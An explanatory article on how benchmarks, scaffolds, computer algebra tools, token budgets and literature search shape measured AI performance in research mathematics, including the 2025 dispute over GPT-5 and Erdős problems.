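# AI Models in Research Mathematics: How Tools, Prompts and Compute Change What They Can Do

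## What happens when a model is tested on hard mathematics

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve mathematical problems that take specialists hours or days, and in 2026 they began to settle well-known questions that no human had answered. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, by counting how many each model solves correctly. A model's score can change with the tools and instructions it is given, the amount of computing it may use and the number of attempts it is allowed, all of which the tester chooses. Researchers use the word elicitation for choosing these conditions to bring out a model's best performance on a task.

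FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a convenient example because Epoch has published the exact instructions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the benchmark's 338 problems, which cover most branches of modern mathematics. The 295 problems in Tiers 1-3 range from undergraduate level to what Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The 43 problems in Tier 4 are research-level. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has made twelve problems public and keeps the rest private, which lowers the risk that the answers were in a model's training data.

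### One run, from prompt to score

A scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is an ordinary program that runs the test. It passes the problem to the model, runs the model's tool calls, manages its memory and collects its answer. Epoch AI's scaffold starts with a prompt, a page of instructions that ends with the problem and the type of answer required. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the same text for the easier tiers. The prompt allows the model to think out loud, run Python code and submit an answer once it is confident. Epoch also advises the model to start with a high-level plan, write down key findings now and then, and check its answer against the problem's conditions before submitting it.

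Current models then reason at length before they answer, and the tester controls roughly how long through the reasoning effort setting. Results tables often list one model several times, marked "medium", "high" or "xhigh", because it was tested at different settings. At any point the model can write a piece of Python, which the scaffold runs, returning only what the code prints. Each call can last at most 30 seconds, and nothing carries over to the next, so the model has to import its libraries and define its variables again each time. If a search needs an hour of computing, the model must split it across calls or find a piece of theory that makes it smaller. Epoch supplies a few mathematical libraries, including sympy for symbolic algebra and networkx for graphs, but no full computer algebra system such as SageMath, which calculates exactly with symbols, polynomials, groups and graphs.

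Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers charge by the token. Epoch lets a model use up to 1,000,000 tokens on each attempt, counting both what it reads and what it writes. This token budget is ten times what Epoch allowed before November 2025. Once the run reaches 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces the model to submit an answer in its next message, so that it has a good chance of answering before the limit. If the model passes 1,000,000 tokens without answering, the conversation ends.

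A model's context window, the most text it can take into account at one time, may be smaller than its token budget, in which case it can't consult all its earlier work at once. Some scaffolds handle this by compaction, which replaces earlier work in the window with a summary so that the model can continue. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such a scaffold for a sister benchmark of unsolved problems, where each model may write a million tokens per attempt and compacts its work when necessary.

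To finish, the model submits a Python function named "answer", which takes no inputs and returns the result. The function again has 30 seconds to run. This format lets a model submit a formula or a short calculation instead of typing out a long number. The model gets one point if the returned value is correct and none otherwise. Epoch also requires an explanation before the submission but gives no points for it. A blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so a model that cannot solve a problem loses nothing by guessing. A model's solve rate is the share of problems it answers correctly in a stated set-up.

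### Final answers, proofs and open problems

FrontierMath is a final-answer benchmark, which means it grades only the end result. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that this result is typically an integer or a symbolic real number. A program can therefore mark thousands of attempts at almost no cost and compare many models on equal terms. But most research mathematics consists of arguments, and a model can give the correct number with a wrong argument or none at all.

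So far, testing the argument itself has mostly meant asking people to read it. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three referees for each proof. The referees passed a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, which is the standard journals use for "accept with minor revisions", though Scientific American reported that some answers were on the edge of that threshold. A pass is good evidence that a model can produce an argument specialists accept, but the grading is slow and partly subjective, and referees have to repeat it for every new model.

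Open problems have no known answer, so a model cannot have memorised a complete solution, but its attempts are also harder to check. A success shows that the model can add to mathematics, which neither of the other tests can establish. For the sister benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch commissions a program for each problem that can recognise a solution, usually a concrete object that is hard to find and easy to verify. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. They stated each in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and accepted only a complete formal proof or disproof. Failures on both benchmarks are hard to interpret, because Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution that its programs could recognise,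 and in Lean a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it out formally.

### A score belongs to a model and a set-up

A score can be written as S(M, E), where M is the model and E is the set-up. On FrontierMath, E includes everything in the run above: the prompt, the Python tool and its 30-second limit, the token budget, the reasoning effort, the single attempt and the marking rule. It also includes non-mathematical factors, such as the scaffold and the company whose servers run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines such factors across several benchmarks and finds that the scaffold has large effects. On a programming test, a different scaffold changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. In another case, one provider never received the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so an open model performed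 the same at all three levels. The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list scaffold and computing among the possible reasons why Epoch's score for the o3 model differed from the one OpenAI published.

Two set-ups can also give the same S even though the model solves different problems in each. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems twice, once in the ordinary web app with web search and once on Epoch's own scaffold. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. The two runs together solved eight problems, or 17%, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports as the model's pass@2. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts.

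A natural definition of what a model can do follows from the notation. Let the capability of M at cost c be the highest score that any set-up costing at most c would produce:

C(M, c) = max S(M, E), over all set-ups E with cost(E) ≤ c.

The cost belongs in the definition because, without it, a model that needs a million dollars for a problem would count as equal to one that needs ten. Adamczewski and Bloom's experiment shows how much can hang on where the line falls. They allowed $300 per problem, but OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so they metered its work at the prices of an older model, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Within a true $300 the model had resolved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. It had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures at a true cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left that one out. With the line at $500 the same run would have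 scored 3 out of 68. (The model had been pacing itself by the wrong meter, so a cleanly run test might have come out a little differently.)

Nobody can try every set-up, so in practice researchers have only a lower bound on C(M, c), given by the best set-up anyone has found. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given set-up and its score in the best set-up known at the same cost. If a model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 55% with the best known scaffold at the same cost, the gap is 15 points. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a rough version of this idea. Epoch computes its index of general capability from each model's highest score across settings, but does not hold the cost fixed.

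Many published evaluations give too little information for a reader to judge the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, trace the concept to work by the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the test set-up is a claim about one testing configuration. They examined papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

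### What a success proves and a failure does not

A valid solution shows that a model can solve the problem in at least the set-up tested. A failure doesn't show that the model can't solve it, because another prompt, a longer run or a second try might have worked. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, concludes that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound on what its model can do, since an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may get better results.

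Some failures have nothing to do with mathematics. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, the connection to the model kept failing on 3 of the 48 problems, and Epoch marked them wrong after at least ten retries. The same happened on 8 of the 48 problems with xAI's Grok 4, which scored 2% on that run. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer as other possible causes, and treats a single failed item as an observation whose cause still needs to be diagnosed.

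Chance alone can also make a problem look too hard for a model. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven attempts, under identical conditions, at a Tier 4 problem he had written. The solution needs seven conceptual steps and ends in an exact large integer, and one of the eleven attempts succeeded. If the true chance of success is 1 in 11, a single attempt fails 91% of the time and ten attempts in a row all fail 39% of the time, so a tester who stopped after ten could easily have reported that the model couldn't solve the problem.

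One success in eleven shows only a weak ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a problem is within a model's stable capability only if the model's probability of solving it with a fixed computing budget reaches a chosen threshold. That standard is sensible for anyone who wants to rely on the model, but one valid success is enough to show that the model can find the solution.

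A success can be invalid because the model saw the answer in training, or because an agent with web access came across the dataset itself. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so Epoch AI withholds a hold-out set of problems from the developer to test the model on material it has not seen. On the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had no access to. The difference is not statistically significant, but a leak would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

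Lucky guesses are less of a risk when the answer is a large integer, but a model can also make an educated guess by spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming it holds. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that most of the early correct answers in Tier 3 of FrontierMath, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Such an answer legitimately counts as finding the number, but it isn't evidence that the model could have proved it.

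The answer key can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch announced that an audit of FrontierMath had found errors in 42% of the original problems; it corrected 135 and removed 12. A faulty key can in principle reward a model that makes the same mistake, but these errors seem mostly to have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then led Tier 4 with 88%. By September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, and *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that AI had now solved every problem in the tier at least once. That result pools every model, set-up and attempt, so it can reach 100% before any single S(M, E) does.

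## Running code and computer algebra

Epoch gives every model on FrontierMath a Python tool, so FrontierMath scores don't show how much the tool contributes. Other researchers have run the same models on the same problems with and without a tool. Most models score higher with it, but the gain varies widely with the model and the kind of problem. Some of the gain also comes from other changes testers made at the same time.

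### What computation adds

A language model that multiplies two long polynomials in text can make an error at any step, and one error ruins the answer. A computer does the multiplication exactly. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 40 algorithmic tasks. It compared reasoning in prose with writing a program, which either a computer ran or the model traced step by step in text. Programs run by a computer beat prose by 31.6 percentage points, while programs traced by the model beat it by only 0.15 points. On these tasks, the benefit came from reliable execution, and writing in code did not improve the model's thinking.

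Computers are also fast. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that many algorithms that a model could in principle carry out in text would not fit into any feasible token budget. If checking one case takes ten tokens, checking ten million takes 100 million tokens, a hundred times what Epoch allows for a whole problem. A short program might check them all in seconds.

Mathematicians use this speed to look for counterexamples, check formulas they have derived by hand, and work out small cases to look for patterns. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a counting problem by starting from small cases. The problem concerns arrangements of the numbers from 1 to 2n that alternately fall and rise, restore the original order when applied twice, and contain no four entries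 in increasing order. GPT-5.5 had the computer list them for small n and got the counts 1, 2, 6, 14, 35, 89. It then wrote a faster program to extend the sequence and compared the result with combinations of the Motzkin numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, 51. The formula M(n+1) − 2M(n−1) + M(n−3) fitted. For n = 5, it gives 51 − 18 + 2 = 35.

A match of this kind is strong evidence but not a proof. In *Albilich*, Gong, Zeng and Yang (2026) built a rule into their research system that a finite computation can establish a finite claim or supply a counterexample, but cannot by itself establish a statement about infinitely many cases. That requires a separate argument that the computed cases cover all the others. Their system gave such an argument for an open question about finite groups. It reduced every possible action of one particular group to a finite list of configurations, then checked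 the list with GAP, a program for group theory.

### One loop, step by step

Snopov and Magai let models use SageMath in a loop known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model reasons about the problem, calls the tool, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it submits an answer. Agents that write proofs in Lean, such as those in *AutoformBench* (2026), work in a similar loop, with a proof checker in place of SageMath. The best example in Snopov and Magai's study is a problem about knots that GPT-5.5 solved.

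A torus knot is a closed loop that winds around the surface of a doughnut. The problem concerns a family of these knots, each with an extra twist in two neighbouring strands. Each has p strands, and a second number, k, sets how often they wind around. The theory of knot Floer homology assigns two whole numbers to each knot, the torsion order and the second torsion order. The problem is to find a formula for each in terms of p. SageMath has no command for either order, so the model had to find related quantities that SageMath could compute.

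GPT-5.5 first entered a knot in SageMath as a braid, a pattern of crossing strands, and checked which functions were available for braids. One of them computes the Alexander polynomial, a classical invariant of a knot. The model ran it for p from 2 to 6 with k = 1. In theory, the torsion order for knots of this type depends on the gaps between the exponents in that polynomial, so the model wrote code to extract the exponents. The code crashed with a TypeError because SageMath did not represent them consistently. GPT-5.5 adapted the code in response to the error message and ran it again.

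For p = 3 the polynomial has terms with exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The gaps between these exponents are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, so the largest is 2. For p = 4, 5 and 6 the largest gaps were 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The model conjectured that the torsion order is always p − 1.

It then arranged the gaps as powers of a variable U in a matrix, and had SageMath reduce the matrix to a standard diagonal form, the Smith normal form. For p from 4 to 8, the highest power on the diagonal was (p − 2)/2, rounded down. The model repeated both calculations for k = 2 and k = 3 with smaller values of p. Neither number changed, which suggested that k does not matter. When the model tried larger values of p, SageMath ran out of time or crashed, so the model submitted the two formulas it had. Both agree with the theorem in the problem's source paper.

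The model used the theory to decide what to compute, then read the formulas off the computed data. As with the Motzkin numbers, the result is a well-supported conjecture and not a proof, though it gets full marks on a final-answer benchmark. Mathematicians also find conjectures this way, but they would still have to prove them.

### Fifteen models with and without SageMath

The knot problem was one of 133 that Snopov and Magai gave to 15 models in July 2026. They took the problems from RealMath, a benchmark of questions and answers extracted from recent research papers. They started with 633 problems and kept the 219 whose answers a program could compare and for which a language model judged that SageMath would be useful. The final 133 came from these 219. This selection favours computation, so the gains on research mathematics as a whole are probably smaller.

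Each model attempted every problem once without tools and once with them. With tools, it could make up to 15 calls in total to SageMath and a documentation search service, and each SageMath calculation could run for up to 45 seconds. A program compared the final answer with the published one. If the program found no match, three language models voted on whether the two answers were equivalent.

All 15 models solved more problems with tools, with a mean gain of 9.7 percentage points. The table gives the results for seven of them and the average number of tokens each used per problem in the tool runs.

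| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tokens per problem, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 34,000 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 66.9% | 72.9% | 70,000 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 230,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52.6% | 63.2% | 240,000 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | 205,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 556,000 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 39,000 |

Qwen gained the most, 27.8 points (37 of the 133 problems), and Kimi the least, 1.5 points (two problems). Kimi's gain could easily be luck, since each problem was attempted only once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven additional problems with tools but failed three that it had solved without them. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 models improved, or a gain as large as Qwen's.

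The benefit of tools also varied by field. In combinatorics, where a program can often list all the small cases, the average solve rate rose from 41% to 60%. In partial differential equations it rose by only 2.2 points. Surprisingly, no model solved more than 44% of the group theory problems, and the strongest models did not improve, even though SageMath covers group theory very well. Eleven of the 133 problems were not solved by any model, with or without tools, and Snopov and Magai think these need theoretical insight that calculation does not supply. Another four problems were solved only by models without tools.

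### How strong and weak models use the tool

Most runs either ended within three or four rounds or used all 15 calls, with few in between. The four models with the highest scores mostly had short runs. Snopov and Magai interpret this to mean that these models usually reach an answer by reasoning and then use a few calls to check it, while weaker models use the tool to search for an answer. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the limit on 90 of the 133 problems and Kimi on 86. Long runs therefore more often indicate that a model is stuck than help it find an answer, although harder problems also take more calls. Cutting a weak model's runs short would not make it stronger.

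The models that gained least were often unable to get any usable result from SageMath. Grok 4.3 repeatedly wrote whole programs on one line in a form that Python does not accept, and rarely fixed this after seeing the error message. It produced 248 of the study's 336 syntax errors. About half of Kimi's calls failed, some because they ran out of time and others because they relied on variables from an earlier call, which this set-up, like Epoch's, did not keep. Claude Opus 4.7 never relied on variables from an earlier call.

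Models differed even more in what they did after a failed call. GPT-5.5's next call succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5 tended to start an enumeration too large to finish and then retry slight variations of it. Sonnet 5 still gained 7.5 points overall, so a model can benefit from the tool without using it well. The small gains for Grok and Kimi, though, are weak evidence of how much computer algebra could help them. A scaffold that kept variables between calls, or a prompt that warned against one-line programs, might have helped both.

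### Why token use rose so much

Tools increased the average number of tokens used per problem. The increase ranged from a factor of 4.5 for Fugu-Ultra, a Sakana AI system that coordinates several models, to a factor of 99 for Qwen. The additional tokens did not lead to a proportionate gain in problems solved. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and used the fewest tokens, while MiniMax used 16 times as many and scored 19.6 percentage points lower.

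The factor of 99 is misleading, however, because Qwen used only about 2,300 tokens per problem without tools. That is very little for research mathematics, so almost any longer method would have produced a huge multiple. The other two models with factors above 50 used similarly few tokens without tools. A loop also tends to use more tokens than a direct answer because the model has to process the earlier exchange again at each turn.

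Gong and colleagues ran a model as an agent with and without computer algebra, changing nothing else. On one open problem in group theory, the run with computer algebra used 6.8 million tokens, 32% fewer than the 10.0 million used without it. Neither run solved the problem, and with only one run of each, the difference may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that the much higher token use in the SageMath study comes from replacing a direct answer with a long agent loop, and that computer algebra itself can reduce token use.

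Qwen's 27.8-point gain does not fit the earlier definition of an elicitation gap, which compares set-ups at the same cost, because the tool runs used a hundred times as many tokens as the runs without tools. SageMath took up only 4% of Qwen's time in the tool runs, and reasoning took up most of the rest. Some of the gain may therefore come from thinking longer, which Qwen could perhaps have done without SageMath. Snopov and Magai acknowledge that they cannot credit the gains to computer algebra alone, because their tool runs combined SageMath, documentation, a different prompt and a budget of calls.

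They also conclude that the token budget is not the bottleneck in solving such problems. The evidence for that is weaker because it comes from comparing different models. GPT-5.5 is both better and more concise than MiniMax, but we can't infer from this how either would do with a larger or smaller budget.

### When the task is to find an object

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on problems where a computer should help even more. In each of the 329 problems, the model must find an object that satisfies a list of conditions, such as a colouring of a network in which no two neighbours share a colour, or correctly report that none exists. Without tools, the model had to answer directly, while with tools it had up to eight rounds in which to run Python, including SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once). A model that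 can translate the problem into logical conditions can leave the search to the solver.

Access to Python raised GPT-5.5's score from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet moved from eleventh place among the 12 models to fourth. Grok 4.20 fell from second to fifth, even though its score rose from 58.1% to 66.6%. Anyone who chose a model from the no-tools ranking would have overlooked Sonnet, even though it was one of the best models with Python.

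Without tools, Sonnet was right about whether an object existed in 72.0% of cases, but in most of the cases where one did exist, it could not write down a valid one. The gain from tools came from this construction step, because solvers are good at building large objects that satisfy every condition.

The no-tools runs did not show the models at their best. Sonnet had no budget for extended thinking, so Python partly made up for reasoning that it could have done beforehand. Pati and colleagues also capped each model's output at 16,384 tokens. With tools, GPT-5.5 ran into a length limit on 45 fewer problems (10 instead of 55) and solved 46 more. Claude Opus 4.7 ran into one on 124 fewer problems and solved 115 more. These need not be the same problems, and a longer limit would not have fixed every failure, but the cap may explain a good part of both gains. Python clearly helped these two models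 reach an answer in fewer tokens. Their average cost per problem fell by about half, from $0.28 to $0.15 for GPT-5.5 and from $0.43 to $0.21 for Opus 4.7. The elicitation gap is real because both models scored higher for less money, even if a more generous no-tools test would have narrowed it.

Python did not help every model. The two DeepSeek models gained about two points each, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B lost three. On an easier set of 266 problems, DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped from 82.7% without tools to 71.8% with them. Tool use also introduced new failures on the harder set, where V4-Pro often used up its rounds or failed to submit an answer in a readable form.

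The number of rounds also mattered. Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded runs, counting only answers reached within four rounds. Sonnet's score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.9% to 63.2%. These estimates are pessimistic, because the models were not told of any limit and might have answered in fewer rounds if they had been. Even so, describing a set-up as "with Python" is too vague without stating how often the model could use it.

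### The Leipzig benchmark

The problems in both of these studies suited a computer. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) tried to write questions that calculation alone would not solve. Between April and mid-May 2026, 49 mathematicians contributed 100 questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. Algebraic geometry and combinatorics have the most questions. One of the shorter questions is how many permutations of 20 elements avoid the patterns 1324 and 2314 and have exactly 30 inversions, which are pairs of elements in the wrong order. There are more than two quintillion permutations of 20 elements, too many to check one by one.

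Each question had to have a single, well-defined answer that nobody could realistically guess. Contributors could use computer algebra in their own solutions, but not as the core of the question. The solution also had to rest on published work, so that a model would not fail merely for lack of a source. The organisers tested each question on five leading models and accepted it only if at most three answered correctly. The models' replies and a later review exposed mistakes in several questions and answers, which the contributors corrected.

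In these first runs the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single attempt. (Later rounds allowed repeated attempts.) The organisers had switched off code and web search to get better results. In earlier trials with code, the models had resorted to brute-force calculations that ended in timeouts and errors, and had generally done worse than without it. Stump and colleagues give no figures for those trials.

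Code hurt here but helped in the SageMath study, which also included GPT-5.5. One likely reason is the choice of problems, since Snopov and Magai kept those that suited SageMath and the Leipzig rules discouraged them. Another likely reason is the prompt. Snopov and Magai told the models to "prefer targeted verification over broad computation", to run small checks, and to switch to a lighter method when a calculation failed. These instructions discourage the behaviour that the Leipzig organisers saw. No one has tested the two explanations separately.

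In September 2026 the organisers ran newer models on the same questions, this time with both code and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90, whereas it had solved 68 with web search but no code. Contamination can't explain the difference, because the model was the same in both runs. But some of the 22 additional solutions may come from longer thinking, because the run with code used the maximum reasoning effort and the run without code used the "xhigh" setting.

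In the run without code, GPT-5.6 Sol gave no answer to 16 questions because it searched the web repeatedly until it had used up its token budget. It got 81% of the other 84 questions right. At that rate it would have solved about 13 of the 16 and scored about 81 in total. That estimate is probably too high, since the unanswered questions were presumably harder than average, but it suggests that much of the gap between 68 and 90 comes from runs that never finished. Code may well have prevented these failures by giving the model something more useful to do than search. A clean test would repeat the run without code at maximum effort, and ideally also without web search.

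Stump and colleagues think that the newer models balance code, search and reasoning much better than the spring models did. If so, advice about whether to let a model run code goes out of date quickly. A tester who disabled code in September because it had worsened results in April would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a no-tools score measures

A no-tools score measures what a model can work out in its own text, within the thinking time and output length the tester allows. It depends on both mathematical understanding and the ability to carry out long calculations without error. Sonnet scored 18.5% on MathConstraint mainly because it could not do such calculations reliably.

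The score without tools is the right one for claims about the model's own reasoning, such as whether a new training method improved it. It is also right for people who will use the model without tools, and for questions that a program would answer outright, if the test is meant to measure something other than programming.

Some evidence suggests that tools can make written arguments worse even as they improve the answers. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition-level problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. With Python, the average share of correct final answers rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. However, the written solutions omitted slightly more of the steps in the reference solution (48.8% against 46.2%), and a language model acting as judge preferred the no-tools solution in 52.4% of comparisons. Some models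 tried many values by computer and then treated the result as proof. The differences are small, two of the seven models went the other way in the judge's comparison, and all seven date from 2025, but any model that can check many cases quickly could easily make the same mistake.

The score with tools is better evidence of what a model can do in mathematics, because mathematicians have computers and a model that fails a problem through an arithmetic slip may well have understood it. A report is most informative when it gives scores with and without tools, at the same reasoning effort and a comparable token budget, and states which tools the model had, how many calls it could make and how long each could run. Comparing one developer's no-tools score with another's score with Python provides very little evidence about which model is better.

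## Searching the literature, and telling a found proof from a new one

Access to the literature can help a model by supplying either an obscure theorem that a solution needs or the solution itself. If the model finds the solution, a correct answer shows that it can search and read, but is little evidence of whether it could have solved the problem on its own. Tests of literature access have given very different results, partly because they differ in whether the model could find a needed theorem or the solution itself.

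### Mixed results

In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its runs on 290 private FrontierMath problems (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. ChatGPT Agent presumably couldn't just look up the answers, since Epoch keeps the problems private. Epoch thinks search helped because some problems require adapting fairly obscure knowledge.

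That explanation is plausible, but Epoch had no runs of ChatGPT Agent with search switched off. OpenAI, which had access to part of the benchmark, also conducted the 16 runs itself. In a single run, ChatGPT Agent solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-5 (27% against 29%), so if search made the difference, it mainly changed which problems the model could solve.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) is a benchmark of open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. On a sample of 100 conjectures, three models did no better when given an offline copy of 476,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv. Each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small gain, but probably not a large one.

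Search hindered GPT-5.6 Sol on the Leipzig benchmark by using up its token budget on 16 questions in the run without code. Stump and colleagues had encouraged contributors to go beyond what a research paper would contain, for example with a long worked case. A model could find the relevant theory online, but often not the answer.

### Why the library did not help

The type of problem probably explains much of the difference. Few people had studied the OEIS conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia entry lists no links or references. Some of the solutions are mostly computation. One model disproved a 2013 conjecture about the remainders of the numbers 2^k − k by showing that it fails at n = 550,172, and a paper would probably not have helped with that. Many of the other proofs use standard techniques for prime numbers and binomial coefficients, which a strong model can use without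 looking them up.

A published theorem is also less useful to a model working in Lean than to one writing an ordinary proof, which can simply cite it. The model working in Lean can use the theorem only if someone has already formalised it or if it writes out the proof itself, which, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, may take more work than the rest of the argument.

The kind of search may matter too. Adamczewski's agents had a command line and the papers' source files, and a simple text search misses papers that describe the same idea in different words. A live search engine can be better at finding such papers, and it also covers journals and books that are not on arXiv. The collection ends in 2022 and many of the conjectures are newer, though this matters less if the techniques they need are old. Papers that have been public for years are also probably in the models' training data, so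 the library may have added little. Adamczewski did not test these explanations separately.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, came closer to a controlled test by varying access to the literature while keeping the problems the same. They gave seven AI agents 40 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and now have solutions, and again accepted only Lean proofs. Without access to the literature, the agents solved between 0 and 7 of the 40, and most of these successes were on the same three problems, which have short solutions. With live web search, they solved up to 27.

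However, the agents had nearly always fetched the published solution first, and many of the solutions were already available as Lean proofs. Without such help, no agent solved any of the problems that are still open. For recently solved problems, almost all the gain from web access came from finding the solution. The experiment provides less evidence about how much an obscure theorem helps when there is no published solution to find.

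### The Erdős problems of October 2025

The difference between finding an existing proof and devising a new one became the subject of a public controversy in October 2025. Thomas Bloom, co-author of *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems of Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Bloom explaining that "open" only means he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem.

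Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the episode began. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI, and the two used the model to look for solutions to other problems.

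Sellke announced that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, made a stronger claim in a now-deleted post. He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had all been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had not known about. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus blamed the phrase "found a solution", which many readers took to mean that the model had come up with the solution itself.

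The following month, OpenAI researchers and outside scientists published a more careful account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They present the ten results as literature search and argue that such search is valuable in itself. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on another Erdős problem before finding that someone had already solved it, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

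Their examples show that the searches were difficult. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might contain the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the right one on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and proves a more general result in different terms. The answer to problem 1043 is in a brief comment between two theorems. Most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated for Sawhney and Sellke. They saw no invented references, although the model sometimes overrated partial results.

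A forgotten proof is as good as a new one for a mathematician who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true. But Weil presented the ten results as evidence that GPT-5 can solve open problems, when they are evidence that it can search and read mathematics.

### From retrieval to new ideas

Evaluators call a test contaminated if the model has already seen the answers. In research mathematics, contamination is a matter of degree. Tao (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI announcements often omit, among other facts, the degree of contamination with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range that starts with the model reproducing a solution from its training data. Further along, the model applies or combines known results, which can be legitimate research, since human mathematicians do this all the time.

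A model can reproduce a known proof without a search tool, and its users may not notice. Bubeck and colleagues describe how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code built from graphs. After several faulty arguments, the model gave an elegant proof that such a code needs at least about n/2 checks, where n is the number of vertices in the graph. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that this bound is exact, and thought they had settled a question they had wondered about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, its answer cited Alon's paper. So turning off web search doesn't keep the literature out of a test, and it can make the source of an argument harder to trace.

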